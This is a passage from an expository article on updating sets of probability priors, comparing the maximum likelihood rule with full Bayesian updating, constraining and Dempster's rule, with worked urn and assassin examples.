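with positive weights that add up to 1. Its likelihood is the same average of the likelihoods of p_1 to p_k. It equals m only if each of them has likelihood m, so the most likely priors in co(K) are exactly the averages of the most likely priors in K. Conditioning divides them all by m and leaves the weights as they were. The updated version of co(K) is therefore the convex hull of the updated version of K.

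Replacing a set of priors with its convex hull does not change maxmin choices. An act's expected utility under an average of priors is the average of its expected utilities under those priors, so it cannot be lower than the lowest of them. *Separation Properties of Sets of Probability Measures* (2013) states the general fact that a set and its convex hull have the same lower and upper expectations.

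With infinitely many states, the hull may not be closed and must be replaced by its weak* closure. The result still holds for the closed hulls. By a theorem of Milman, every extreme point of the closed hull of K lies in K. The most likely priors in the closed hull form a closed face, whose extreme points are therefore most likely priors in K. By the Krein–Milman theorem, the face is the closed hull of those points.

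Suppose someone considers only b = 0 and b = 2/3 in the urn and learns "not red". Both priors gave this report probability 2/3, so she keeps both, and blue is now either impossible or certain. If she had started from the full range, she would also allow every probability in between, but a unit bet on either remaining colour is worth 0 in both cases. The argument works because the rule keeps only priors that reach the exact maximum, and an average cannot reach it unless all its components do. An average can pass a lower threshold even when one of its components falls short, so for rules with thresholds it matters whether one takes the hull first.

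### Events with probability zero

If some priors in C give E probability zero and others do not, the highest likelihood is positive, so the maximum likelihood rule discards the priors that give E probability zero and never divides by zero. Full Bayesian updating has to exclude those priors explicitly, as Pires does when she derives it from axioms. With those priors excluded, her axioms imply only that the updated set contains the conditional distributions of the remaining priors. To show that it contains nothing else, she assumes that every prior gives E a positive probability. Cheng makes the same assumption throughout.

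Conditioning every prior can also turn a closed set into one that is not closed. Let red have a probability x between 0 and 1/2, let blue have any probability between x² and x, and let green have the rest. This set is closed and convex, and it includes certainty of green, at x = 0. After "not green", the priors with blue at x² give red the probability 1/(1 + x), which approaches 1 as x shrinks but never reaches it, because "not green" has probability zero at x = 0. Full Bayesian updating therefore allows red every probability from 1/2 up to but not including 1, so the expected utility of a bet on blue gets arbitrarily close to 0 but has no minimum. The maximum likelihood rule keeps only the prior that gives red and blue probability 1/2 each. If every prior in a compact set gives E a positive probability, the lowest likelihood is also positive, and the updated set is closed under both rules.

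When every prior gives E probability zero, both full Bayesian updating and the maximum likelihood rule fail. The same problem arises with a single prior, so Grove and Halpern treat it as largely separate from the question of how to update sets. In *Updating confidence in beliefs*, Hill (2022) proposed a rule that also covers such events. In his theory, a person holds some beliefs with more confidence than others, and when she is surprised she first gives up those she is less confident in. Full Bayesian updating and the maximum likelihood rule are both special cases of this rule.

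### Repairs for sets that are not closed

The usual remedy for an open set is to replace it by its closure. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) either excludes sets such as the open interval from 0 to 1/2 or defines a credal set as the closure of a convex hull. In the two-state example, the closure adds the prior that gives state 2 probability 1, and the maximum likelihood rule then keeps only that prior. A good argument for taking the closure is that the person's choices before the update do not change if maxmin expected utility takes the infimum where no minimum exists, because a set and its closure then give every act the same value.

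Taking the closure of C may greatly change her choices after updating, even if C had a most likely prior. Suppose C contains every prior that gives green a positive probability, and also the prior that splits its probability evenly between red and blue. This set is convex. After "not green", only the even split has likelihood 1, and a unit bet on red is worth 1/2. The closure of C contains every prior, so after the same report every division of probability between red and blue remains, and the bet is worth 0. Two people, one with C and the other with its closure, agree about every act before the report but disagree about this bet after it. This is why the result on convex hulls requires a compact set. Full Bayesian updating is not affected, because any prior that the closure adds and that gives E a positive probability has a conditional distribution that is a limit of conditional distributions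 already in the updated set.

The other remedy is to keep every prior whose likelihood is within a small tolerance of the supremum. This set is never empty, and no priors need to be added to C. For the bettor who allows every b below 2/3, a tolerance of 0.1 keeps the priors with b of at least 0.567. After "not green", the probability of red is between 0.33 and 0.37, and a unit bet on blue is worth 0.63, compared with 0.67 if she had closed her set first. In the example with states 0, 1, 2 and so on, a tolerance of 0.01 gives state 2 an upper probability of just under 1/99, so single states remain possible and countable additivity is preserved.

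But the person has to choose the tolerance, and the maximum likelihood principle doesn't determine that choice. As the tolerance shrinks to zero, the priors she keeps approach the most likely priors of the weak* closure, so for a small tolerance the two remedies give nearly the same answer on any finite set of states.

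## Comparison with conditioning every prior and with constraining

The two main alternatives to the maximum likelihood rule are full Bayesian updating, which conditions every prior, and constraining, which keeps only the priors that already give the event probability 1. In Ellsberg's original urn, constraining and the maximum likelihood rule gave the same answer after "not green". All three rules differ if the bettor knows that the urn holds 30 red balls, at least 20 blue and at least 10 green, so that the number of blue balls, B, lies between 20 and 50. After the bettor learns that the ball is not green, the prior with B blue balls gives red the probability 30/(30 + B).

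| After "not green" | Priors kept | Probability of red | Value of a unit bet on blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraining | none | none | none |
| Maximum likelihood rule | B = 50 | 3/8 | 5/8 |
| Full Bayesian updating | every B from 20 to 50 | from 3/8 to 3/5 | 2/5 |

Constraining returns nothing because even the prior with 50 blue balls gave the report a probability of only 8/9.

### How the three results are related

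If some prior in C gives E probability 1, the most likely priors are exactly those with p(E) = 1, because no likelihood can be higher. Constraining keeps these same priors, and conditioning on E leaves them unchanged, so the maximum likelihood rule and constraining return the same set. If no prior in C gives E probability 1, constraining returns the empty set.

If all the priors give E the same positive probability, each of them attains the maximum, so C*(E) is the whole of C. The maximum likelihood rule then conditions every prior and gives the same result as full Bayesian updating.

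In every other case where the highest likelihood is positive, the most likely priors are still members of C that gave E a positive probability. Full Bayesian updating conditions these priors along with others, so it returns every distribution that the maximum likelihood rule returns. The maximum likelihood range for any event therefore lies inside the full Bayesian range, as 3/8 lies inside the range from 3/8 to 3/5. For the same reason, if every conditioned prior ranks one act above another, the maximum likelihood rule never reverses that ranking.

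According to *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* (2021), the two rules agree for rectangular sets, even when the likelihoods differ. In such a set, the probabilities of the possible reports vary independently of the probabilities conditional on each report. Every conditional distribution therefore belongs to at least one of the most likely priors, so discarding the less likely priors removes none of these distributions. The coin of unknown bias tossed alongside the urn was a simple case.

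### The case for conditioning every prior

Pires argues that full Bayesian updating suits a cautious person, because someone who judges acts by their worst case would reject a prior only if sure that it could not be the true one. She concedes that the rule can look extreme, because the person keeps using priors that gave a very small probability to what has just happened.

Her formal argument uses an axiom that links choices before and after learning an event E. If a person who has learned E is indifferent between an act f and a sure amount y, then beforehand she must also be indifferent between y and the act that yields f if E occurs and y if it does not. In the urn with at least 20 blue and 10 green balls, full Bayesian updating makes a unit bet on blue worth 0.4 after "not green". Before the report, an act that yields 1 for blue, 0 for red and 0.4 for green has its lowest expected value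 with 20 blue and 40 green balls. That value is (20 + 16)/90 = 0.4, as the axiom requires. The maximum likelihood rule makes the bet on blue worth 0.625 after "not green", but the same act with 0.625 for green is worth only (20 + 25)/90 = 0.5 beforehand, so the rule violates the axiom. Pires proved that when every prior gives E a positive probability, only full Bayesian updating satisfies the axiom.

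Another argument for full Bayesian updating is that it protects against a kind of betting loss that happens whatever the outcome. Suppose that after every possible report, all the remaining priors gave some event a higher probability than any prior gave it before. A bookmaker could then buy a bet on that event from the person and sell it back to her at a higher price once the report came in. Full Bayesian updating rules this out because, under each prior, the original probability of an event is a weighted average of its probabilities after the possible reports, so after at least one report it does not rise. According to *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017), this protection is why many authors, including Peter Walley and Jean-Yves Jaffray, regard full Bayesian updating as the only coherent rule. The maximum likelihood rule does not offer it, because different reports may select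 different priors.

Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, are less categorical. They model the person as playing against a bookie who picks a distribution from C, and she chooses the act with the smallest worst-case expected loss. If the bookie picks after seeing the evidence, she does best to condition every prior. If the bookie picks beforehand, conditioning is not always best, and for some sets she should ignore the evidence. Grünwald and Halpern conclude that there is no single right way to update a set. In their model, the case for full Bayesian updating depends on whether the person should guard against an opponent who already knows what she has learned.

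### The case for constraining

Frans Voorbraak proposed constraining in *Probabilistic Belief Expansion and Conditioning* (1996) and defended it more fully in *Probabilistic Belief Change* (2013). He started from the AGM theory of belief change, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. In its simplest form, the theory represents a person's beliefs as a set of sentences that contains all its own logical consequences. In expansion, the simplest kind of change, she learns a sentence consistent with her beliefs, adds it and everything that follows from it together with those beliefs, and gives nothing up. Most researchers took conditioning to be the probabilistic version of expansion, since conditioning on E also adds E to what has probability 1.

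Voorbraak objected that conditioning can remove beliefs as well as add them. A set of priors corresponds to a list of statements about probabilities, and for Ellsberg's urn the list contains "red has probability 1/3". After the report "not green", conditioning every prior leaves red with any probability from 1/3 to 1, so that statement no longer holds. Constraining, like expansion, adds "'not green' has probability 1" to the list and keeps the rest, and the one remaining prior still gives red probability 1/3.

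Constraining also never increases a person's ignorance. Voorbraak (1999), in *Partial Probability*, provisionally measured ignorance by the gap between the upper and lower probabilities of an event, averaged over all events. For Ellsberg's urn, with eight events, the average gap is 1/3. After the report "not red", full Bayesian updating lets blue have any probability from 0 to 1, and the average gap grows to 1/2. Voorbraak measured uncertainty separately, by the highest entropy (a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability) among the distributions in the set and their averages. Here that falls from 1.58 bits to 1, so the report leaves the bettor more ignorant about the odds but less uncertain about the ball. In Voorbraak's view, conditioning mainly reduces uncertainty, while constraining mainly reduces ignorance.

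A person who starts with every possible distribution can reach Ellsberg's C by constraining with the statement that red has probability 1/3. She can add further statements later without losing that one. Ordinary conditioning cannot use the statement, because it is not an event. Hill counts complete ignorance as a problem for both full Bayesian updating and the maximum likelihood rule. Voorbraak considered generalised kinds of conditioning that accept statements about probabilities, and found that a later update could undo an earlier one.

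Replacing a set of probabilities with its convex hull before constraining it can lose conclusions when the constraint compares probabilities, though not when the constraint is that an event has probability 1. In an example from *Partial Probability*, a robot has to find an open door. One source reports that one of two doors is twice as likely to be open as the other, and a second source reports that door 1 is more likely to be open than door 2. Together, the reports imply that door 1 is twice as likely to be open as door 2. Suppose the robot's designer took the convex hull of the probabilities allowed by the first report before applying the second. The hull would include averages under which the doors are almost equally likely to be open, so the conclusion would no longer follow.

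### Evidence about a case and evidence about the odds

Voorbraak did not recommend constraining for most evidence, and he explained why with a story that Philippe Smets had introduced in 1988. One of three assassins, Peter, Paul and Mary, has killed Mr Jones on the orders of Big Boss, who tossed a fair coin to decide between a man and a woman. Nobody knows how he would have chosen between the two men. Every prior therefore gives Mary 1/2, and Peter and Paul share the other half in unknown proportions. We then learn that Peter was at the police station at the time of the murder.

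Constraining keeps only the prior in which Peter had no chance of being chosen, so Paul and Mary each have probability 1/2. The maximum likelihood rule gives the same answer, since that prior gave "not Peter" probability 1. Full Bayesian updating allows Paul any probability from 0 to 1/2 and Mary any from 1/2 to 1. Voorbraak sided with full Bayesian updating because Peter's alibi makes it less likely that the coin picked a man, by an amount that depends on the unknown probability that Big Boss would choose Peter.

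He separated specific information, which concerns the case at hand, from general information, which concerns the probabilities themselves. Peter's alibi is specific. If an undercover agent reported that Big Boss would always have chosen Paul over Peter, that would be general, and constraining would be the right response. A variation supports the distinction. Suppose that, after learning of the alibi, the police read a reliable report that Big Boss would have tossed a second fair coin to choose between the men. Applying this report to the original set leaves one prior, with 1/4 for each man and 1/2 for Mary, and conditioning on the alibi then gives Paul 1/3 and Mary 2/3. Anyone who had already constrained on the alibi could not take the report into account, because the only remaining prior gives Peter probability zero.

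The same objection applies to the maximum likelihood rule, whose user treats the alibi as if it were the agent's report that Big Boss would always have chosen Paul. The alibi is some evidence about Big Boss's habits, since "not Peter" was twice as probable if he always chose Paul as if he always chose Peter, but a ratio of two to one is a weak reason for becoming certain of those habits. The later report about the second coin also contradicts what the user has concluded.

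*Jeffrey's rule of conditioning generalized to belief functions* (2013) credits Didier Dubois and Henri Prade with distinguishing between revising a probability in light of new information and merely focusing on a narrower class of cases. With a single prior, the distinction hardly matters in practice, because Bayes' rule handles both.

General information may not call for constraining either. Grove and Halpern (2013), in *Probability Update*, discuss van Fraassen's puzzle about Judy Benjamin, a lost soldier who thinks she is equally likely to be in any of four areas, two in friendly Blue territory and two in enemy Red territory. Headquarters radios that if she is in Red territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in a particular one of its two areas. Van Fraassen read the message as an instruction to make her beliefs agree with it. If Judy's set contained only her one prior, constraining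 on the message would leave it empty. Grove and Halpern instead read the message as a fact about what headquarters believes. Judy can then condition on having received it, if she has beliefs about what headquarters might have believed and said. On their assumptions, the probability of Blue territory stays at 1/2, which is also the answer most people give. This requires a richer model of the situation, and different models may give different answers.

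*Conditioning and AGM-like belief change in the Desirability-Indifference framework* (Coussement, de Cooman and De Vos, 2025) keeps conditioning as a form of belief change and extends AGM's operations to cover it. Its framework is abstract enough to include both classical and quantum probability.

### Grove and Halpern's postulates

In *Updating Sets of Probabilities*, Grove and Halpern compared the rules using seven postulates, which are properties that an update rule might have. The table applies the postulates to six of their rules, including one that discards everything except E, one that always returns nothing, and one that also conditions on every more specific event.

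| Postulate | What it requires | Rules that fail it |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | every updated distribution gives E probability 1 | none |
| P2 | the result does not depend on how finely one describes the states | none |
| P3 | updating on E and then on F gives the same result as updating once on "E and F" | maximum likelihood, forgetting |
| P4 | if every prior already gave E probability 1, the set does not change | forgetting, returning nothing |
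| P5 | the result for a set is the union of the results for its members | maximum likelihood |
| P6 | a single prior yields at most one updated distribution, or else no event's new probability exceeds its conditional probability by more than a fixed factor | forgetting, conditioning on more specific events |
| P7 | in at least one case, the rule returns something although no prior gave E probability 1 | constraining, returning nothing |

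The seventh rule takes the closure of C before conditioning. It agrees with full Bayesian updating on every finite set but differs from it on some infinite ones, so it fails P5.

P1 and P2 are van Fraassen's two requirements, and together they determine the answer for a single prior. Suppose that the prior gives red, blue and green 1/3 each and the report is "not green". Swapping the labels "red" and "blue" changes neither the prior nor the report, so by P2 it cannot change the updated distribution, which must give red and blue 1/2 each. The same reasoning applies to an event whose conditional probability is m/n, after dividing E into n equally likely parts. Irrational probabilities follow by approximation.

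The argument fails when a rule may return a set. The swap must then leave the set as a whole unchanged, but it may exchange the set's members. A set that contains one distribution giving red probability 1 and another giving blue probability 1 meets this requirement, although neither distribution gives the two colours equal probability. Grove and Halpern proved that P1 and P2 still imply that if some updated distribution gives an event less than its conditional probability, another gives it more.

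Their main theorem is that full Bayesian updating and constraining are the only rules that satisfy P1 to P6. P7 then excludes constraining.

Part of the proof deals with rules that sometimes return no distributions. Suppose a rule satisfies P1 to P5 and returns no distributions when a prior gave the event a probability below 0.9, but returns some when the prior gave it more. Let E have probability 0.91 and let F, a part of E, have probability 0.89. A person who learns F directly has no distributions left. If she learns E first, she still has some, and at least one of them gives F a probability of 0.89/0.91 (about 0.98) or more. She therefore still has some after learning F, which violates P3. The same contradiction arises for every cut-off strictly between 0 and 1. With the cut-off at 1, the rule is constraining. If the rule always returns at least one distribution for an event of positive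 probability, the first version of P6 leaves exactly one updated distribution for each prior, and van Fraassen's argument shows that it is the conditional one. P5 extends this to sets. The second version of P6 gives the same result, but the proof is much harder.

Grove and Halpern call the list less compelling than van Fraassen's and don't regard it as a decisive defence of conditioning. They consider P6 a particularly strong condition. They suspected that a more natural one, requiring only that very improbable events stay improbable, could replace it, but could not prove this. They also thought it plausible that other rules, including maximum likelihood, are appropriate in some circumstances.

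### Updating a set prior by prior

When a set contains only one prior, the maximum likelihood rule conditions that prior, because no other prior in the set could have a higher likelihood. If the rule also satisfied P5, updating a larger set would give the conditional distributions of all its priors, which is the result of full Bayesian updating. So any rule that conditions single priors and satisfies P5 must be full Bayesian updating.

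This failure should therefore count for little by itself. Someone who thinks that evidence can favour one prior over another will reject P5, since it forbids comparing priors. P5 is more attractive if each prior stands for a committee member who revises their own opinion and has no authority over the others. Expelling the members who were most surprised by the evidence would then need a separate justification.

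### The order of evidence

The failure of P3 is harder to dismiss, because it can make a person's beliefs depend on the order in which she learned the same facts. Take four states, a, b, c and d, and two priors:

| Prior | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| q | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

If she learns in one step that the state is a or b, p has likelihood 0.5 and q has 0.2, so she keeps p. The probability of a becomes 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

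Suppose instead that she first learns that the state is a, b or c. Now p has likelihood 0.5 and q has 0.9, so she keeps only q and conditions it, which gives probabilities of 1/9 for a, 1/9 for b and 7/9 for c. When she then learns that the state is not c, she conditions again, and the probability of a becomes 0.5. Under full Bayesian updating, the probability of a is 0.8 under p and 0.5 under q, whether she learns that the state is a or b in one step or two. Adding all averages of p and q to the set would not change the maximum likelihood results.

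The second report would have strongly favoured p, which had ruled out c from the start, but the first report had already removed p. The likelihood of both reports together is the product of the likelihoods at each step, which is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for p and 0.9 × 2/9 = 0.2 for q. Applied step by step, the rule keeps only the prior with the highest likelihood at the first step, which is q, even though p has the higher product. *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* calls it a "primacy effect" when earlier information matters more than later information. It considers rules between full Bayesian updating and maximum likelihood, and proves that only full Bayesian updating guarantees that order makes no difference for every set of priors. For some sets, order makes no difference under the maximum likelihood rule either, and Grove and Halpern cite Gilboa and Schmeidler's conditions for this.

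Applying the maximum likelihood rule after each draw can fail badly, as repeated draws from Ellsberg's urn show. When the rule was applied once to nine draws, of which four were blue and two green, it gave blue a probability of 4/9. If the bettor instead applies it after each draw, and the first ball is blue, she keeps only the urn with 60 blue balls and no green ones. The first green ball then has probability zero under her only prior, and she is left with no beliefs.

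Full Bayesian updating avoids order effects only if the person carries the whole set from one update to the next. Grove and Halpern point out that a rule for belief functions, a kind of lower probability, also fails P3 if it stores only the lower probabilities after each update. Different sets can have the same lower probabilities, so she loses some of what she concluded from the first report before the second arrives.

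### Reprocessing all the evidence

A defender of the maximum likelihood rule can reply that a person should always apply it to the original set C and her total evidence, not to a set that the rule has already reduced. In the example with four states, she then assigns probability 0.8 to a whichever report came first. Statisticians use maximum likelihood in the same way, since they estimate again from the whole sample when new data arrive instead of treating the previous estimate as certain. As Grove and Halpern remark, P3 itself assumes that a person remembers the first event when she learns the second.

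The reply requires the person to keep track of more than her current set of priors, but she may have other reasons to do so. In the case of the assassins, Voorbraak concluded that even someone who conditions every prior should remember the original set, because general information may arrive later and should be applied to that set. The belief states in *Partial Probability* therefore store the constraints on probabilities separately from the specific evidence. Learning a further event only narrows the stored evidence, so the order in which events are learned does not matter.

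Under reprocessing, a discarded prior can return. After the report "a, b or c", the person bets as if q were her only prior. After the next report, she drops q and takes back p. Someone who had held only q from the beginning would have the same beliefs after the first report, but would assign probability 0.5 to a after the second. Her current beliefs and the new evidence therefore no longer determine what she should believe next.

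She may also abandon a plan that she made between the two reports. After learning "a, b or c", she gives a and b equal probability. If someone offers her a choice between a sure 0.6 and a bet that pays 1 if the state is a, to be settled only if the state is not c, she plans to take the sure 0.6 because she values the bet at 0.5. When she learns that the state is not c, she reprocesses the evidence, values the bet at 0.8, and takes it instead.

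Yanç (2026), in *The Price of Relearning*, studies the same kind of reversal in organisations that rebuild their sets of probabilities as data arrive. In one example, a hypothesis has a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 before a signal that is four times as likely if the hypothesis is true. Conditioning every prior gives a range from 0.63 to 0.90, while the rebuilt set runs from 0.7 to 0.9. An option that pays 1 if the hypothesis is true and loses 1 if it is false has a worst-case value of 0.26 under the first set and 0.4 under the second. A decision maker who planned to take a safe 0.3 therefore switches to the risky option. Yanç proves that, if the possible evidence is varied enough, a rebuilding rule cannot both match prior-by-prior conditioning exactly and let the set shrink to the truth as data accumulate, unless the set starts with only one distribution. The result covers sets built around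 a current best estimate, so it does not apply directly to the maximum likelihood rule.

It is also unclear which set counts as the original one, except in cases like an urn, where the description of the experiment fixes C. Someone's opinions about the economy or a political opponent already reflect years of evidence that she can't separate from them. If she reprocesses only what she has learned since some arbitrary date, her beliefs will depend on that date, much as they earlier depended on the order of the reports. The reply therefore works best for statistical problems, where the candidate distributions and the data are both explicit.

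## The axioms behind the rule and its match with Dempster's rule

For one large class of sets of priors, the maximum likelihood rule gives the same result whatever order the evidence arrives in, and it coincides with Dempster's rule, a formula for revising degrees of belief that statisticians had known since the 1960s. Gilboa and Schmeidler established the match by deriving the rule from a person's choices as well as from her beliefs.

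### Completing an act

Gilboa and Schmeidler used a person's initial rankings of acts that differ only in the states of an event E to define her preferences after she learns E. As Pires describes the method, one fixes an act h and alters acts f and g so that they yield what h yields wherever E is false. She prefers f to g after learning E exactly when she preferred the altered f to the altered g beforehand. The method uses the same h for every act, so each choice of h defines an update rule for preferences.

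If she maximises expected utility, h makes no difference because it adds the same amount to the expected utility of both completed acts, and every rule in the family amounts to conditioning her single prior. Under maxmin expected utility, h can change which prior is worst for an act, and so can change the ranking.

In Ellsberg's urn, suppose the report is "not green" and the act h yields utility c on green, with c between 0 and 1. Under the prior that gives blue probability b, the completed bet on red has expected utility 1/3 + c(2/3 − b). This is lowest at b = 2/3, where it equals 1/3. The completed bet on blue has expected utility b + c(2/3 − b), which is lowest at b = 0, where it equals 2c/3. The decision maker therefore bets on red after the report if c is below 1/2, and on blue if c is above 1/2.

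The two ends of this range give Ellsberg's comparisons. The completed acts are the bets on red and on blue when c = 0, and the bets on "red or green" and "blue or green" when c = 1. People typically prefer red in the first case and "blue or green" in the second, so the two values of c lead to opposite bets once green has been ruled out.

Gilboa and Schmeidler called the rule pessimistic if h is the best possible consequence and optimistic if h is the worst. Under either rule, the value of an act after E is the sure amount x that is as good as the act when both are completed with h. Under the pessimistic rule, a sure x completed with 1 on green is worth x, because its worst case is the urn without green balls. The bet on blue is then worth 2/3 and the bet on red 1/3, as under the maximum likelihood rule. Under the optimistic rule, a sure x completed with 0 on green is worth only x/3, because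 its worst case is the urn without blue balls. The bet on red is then worth 1 and the bet on blue 0, as if she had kept only the prior that made the report least likely. Keeping the least likely priors has the same kind of basis in choices as the maximum likelihood rule, although it looked perverse as a rule for beliefs.

A short calculation explains the connection with likelihood. Let F(p) be the expected utility of f given E under the prior p. If f is completed with a consequence of utility c, its expected utility under p is

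c + p(E) · (F(p) − c).

When c is better than anything f offers, the bracket is negative, so the completed act does badly under priors that make E likely. When c is worse than anything f offers, the bracket is positive and the opposite holds. But F(p) also varies with the prior, so the likelihood alone need not determine which prior is worst.

### Whether pessimism is a reason

In the "pessimistic" interpretation, as Pires summarizes it, the person implicitly assumes that the best outcome would have followed if E had not occurred, so her later preferences express disappointment that E occurred. Gilboa and Schmeidler thought this suited someone already averse to uncertainty.

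This story does not easily justify the rule. A bettor whose ticket pays only on red or blue should be pleased to hear that the ball is not green, but the rule replaces what she would have received on green with the best prize. Because it does this for every event, she regrets the prize that green would have brought if she learns "not green", and the prize that the other colours would have brought if she learns "green", though she can't have been hoping for both.

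The pessimistic interpretation has some basis in the maxmin rule. As Cheng points out, a person who evaluates an act by its worst case treats a prize outside E as if it had its minimum probability, which is the same as giving E its maximum probability. But after E has occurred, she keeps this worst-case assessment even though the bet that made it the worst case is no longer on offer. The remaining acts may do worse under priors she has discarded, so the "pessimistic" rule never values an act below its value under full Bayesian updating and often values it higher.

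Augustin and Schollmeyer (2021), in *On Focusing, Soft and Strong Revision of Choquet Capacities*, reverse these labels. They call the rule that keeps only the most likely priors "very optimistic", because it excludes every prior that isn't maximally plausible after the evidence. They call the rule that keeps the least likely priors pessimistic, and full Bayesian updating conservative. The mathematics is the same, but Gilboa and Schmeidler's label describes the imagined alternative to E, while Augustin and Schollmeyer's describes how much a person concludes from E.

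Another difficulty appears when a person is partly optimistic to begin with. Eichberger, Grant and Kelsey (2009), in *Comparing Three Ways to Update Choquet Beliefs*, study people who value an act by

(1 − δ) · (expected utility under one prior π) + δ · [α · (best utility) + (1 − α) · (worst utility)].

The number δ measures her lack of confidence in π, and α measures how far she leans towards the best outcome. Suppose δ = 0.2, α = 1/2 and π(E) = 1/2, and consider a unit bet on an event A inside E with π(A) = 1/4. After E, the bet is worth 0.4 if acts are completed with the best consequence and 0.6 if they are completed with the worst.

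This happens because the best consequence now lies outside E for every act, so the optimistic part of the formula is the same for all of them and cancels. Only the pessimistic part depends on what happens inside E, so the updated α is 0 whatever it was before. If the worst consequence lies outside E instead, the pessimistic part cancels and α becomes 1. A person with mixed feelings about uncertainty would therefore become a complete pessimist or a complete optimist after learning anything. Eichberger and colleagues prefer the generalised Bayesian rule, which corresponds to full Bayesian updating for lower probabilities. It leaves α at 1/2 and gives the bet a value of 0.5, while δ rises from 0.2 to 1/3 because π gave E a probability below 1.

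This objection does not apply to the people Gilboa and Schmeidler had in mind, for whom α is 0. In that case, the pessimistic rule and the generalised Bayesian rule give the same updated value. The corresponding set of priors contains every mixture that puts weight 1 − δ on π and weight δ on any other distribution. These priors assign different probabilities to E, but conditioning the ones that assign it the highest probability gives every conditional distribution that the others give.

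The rule's pessimism is therefore best understood as another way to describe what the rule does to the priors. This description is useful because it connects unobservable beliefs with observable choices. If a bettor follows the rule, her ranking of bets on "red or green" and "blue or green" before the draw predicts whether she will bet on red or blue after the report "not green".

### Capacities and their cores

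Gilboa and Schmeidler's match with Dempster's rule concerns beliefs that a capacity can represent. A capacity v assigns 0 to the impossible event and 1 to the whole set of states, and never assigns a larger event less than a smaller one that it contains. It need not be additive. It is convex if, for all events A and B,

v(A or B) + v(A and B) ≥ v(A) + v(B).

The lower probabilities in Ellsberg's urn form such a capacity.

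The core of v is the set of probability distributions p with p(A) ≥ v(A) for every event A. In the urn, a distribution in the core must give red at least 1/3 and "blue or green" at least 2/3, so red gets exactly 1/3. The other lower bounds add no restriction, so the core is the original set C, with b anywhere from 0 to 2/3.

David Schmeidler's theory of Choquet expected utility uses a capacity v directly, without a set of priors. It orders an act's consequences from best to worst and weights each by how much v rises when its states are added to those already counted. For example, an act with utility 3 on blue, 1 on red and 0 on green is worth 3 × 0 + 1 × 1/3 = 1/3, because blue alone has capacity 0 and adding red raises it to 1/3. The maxmin rule gives the same value, since the expected utility, 3b + 1/3, is lowest when the probability of blue, b, is 0. The two values agree for every act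 if v is convex and the set of priors is its core. Gilboa and Schmeidler found that their two approaches to updating coincide for people with such beliefs, whom both theories describe.

### Dempster's rule

The statistician Arthur Dempster proposed a way of conditioning lower probabilities in the 1960s, and Glenn Shafer made it part of a general theory of evidence in 1976. For an event A inside E, the rule is

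v(A | E) = [v(A or not-E) − v(not-E)] / [1 − v(not-E)].

Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that if C is the core of a convex capacity v, Dempster's rule gives the lowest probability of A after a maximum likelihood update on E.

If v is convex, then for any chain of events, each contained in the next, a single prior in the core of v gives every event its lowest possible probability. The proof relies on this fact, which Augustin and Schollmeyer state as a lemma. They note that, under a mild technical condition, it holds only for convex capacities. In the urn, for example, the prior with b = 0 gives both "blue" and "red or blue" their lowest probabilities, 0 and 1/3.

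Now let p be any most likely prior. Making E as probable as possible makes not-E as improbable as possible, so p(not-E) = v(not-E) and p(E) = 1 − v(not-E). Since A and not-E do not overlap,

p(A) = p(A or not-E) − v(not-E) ≥ v(A or not-E) − v(not-E).

Dividing by p(E) shows that no most likely prior gives A a conditional probability below Dempster's value. At least one most likely prior reaches that value. Since not-E is contained in "A or not-E", the lemma implies that some prior in the core gives both events their lowest probabilities. This prior gives not-E the probability v(not-E), so it is a most likely prior, and the inequality holds with equality. The proof requires v(not-E) to be below 1, so that E has a positive upper probability.

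The completed acts lead to the same formula. A unit bet on A, completed with utility 1 outside E, pays on "A or not-E" and is worth v(A or not-E). A sure amount x, completed the same way, is worth x + (1 − x) · v(not-E). Setting the two values equal and solving for x gives Dempster's rule. Completing both acts with 0 outside E instead makes the bet worth v(A) and the sure amount worth x · v(E), which gives the optimistic rule, v(A)/v(E).

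After the report "not green", not-E is green, with lower probability 0. Dempster's rule gives red (1/3 − 0)/(1 − 0) = 1/3 and blue (2/3 − 0)/(1 − 0) = 2/3. The optimistic rule gives red (1/3)/(1/3) = 1 and blue 0/(1/3) = 0.

Eichberger and colleagues compare the rules by how each affects the two sides of a bet. The table restates their formulas in terms of lower and upper probabilities, where B is the part of E on which the bet loses.

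| Rule | Value of a unit bet on A after E | Red after "not green" | Blue after "not green" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 1 − upper(B)/upper(E) | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Optimistic | lower(A)/lower(E) | 1 | 0 |
| Generalised Bayesian | lower(A)/[lower(A) + upper(B)] | 1/3 | 0 |

Dempster's rule applies Bayes' rule to the weight on losing and gives the rest to winning, and the optimistic rule does the reverse. Only the generalised Bayesian rule treats winning and losing alike.

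Different sets can have the same lower probabilities, so matching those does not prove that the updated sets match. *Extended Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Choquet Beliefs* (Cheng, 2021) fills this gap with a theorem of Lloyd Shapley about cooperative games. A closed and convex set is the core of a convex capacity exactly when, for every chain of events, one member of the set gives each event in the chain its highest probability in the set. This is the same condition as in the lemma, because taking complements turns a chain of highest probabilities into a chain of lowest ones. The set of most likely priors keeps this property for events inside E, so the updated set is again the core of a convex capacity, and Dempster's values determine it completely.

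The maximum likelihood rule has an advantage over full Bayesian updating because it turns the core of a convex capacity into the core of another convex capacity. Full Bayesian updating can produce a set that isn't the core of any, so a person who satisfied Schmeidler's theory before updating might no longer satisfy it afterwards. The generalised Bayesian formula avoids this by replacing the conditioned set with the larger core that has the same lower probabilities, but this loses information that the conditioned priors contained.

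Shafer would not have accepted the theorem as an account of what Dempster's rule means. Augustin and Schollmeyer quote him as warning that people who treat degrees of belief as lower bounds on true probabilities, and then combine them by Dempster's rule, are likely to get misleading results. Many followers of the Dempster–Shafer theory regard its numbers as measures of how much the evidence supports a proposition, and assume no unknown probability underlying them. The theorem holds under either interpretation, but only someone who thinks of the capacity as a set of priors can read the rule as a maximum likelihood update, and they must also justify discarding the less likely priors.

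### Why order stops mattering

Suppose a person learns E and then F, where F is a part of E. Under Dempster's rule, the first update gives

v(E but not F | E) = [v(not-F) − v(not-E)] / [1 − v(not-E)],

because "E but not F" together with not-E is simply not-F. The same step gives, for an event A inside F,

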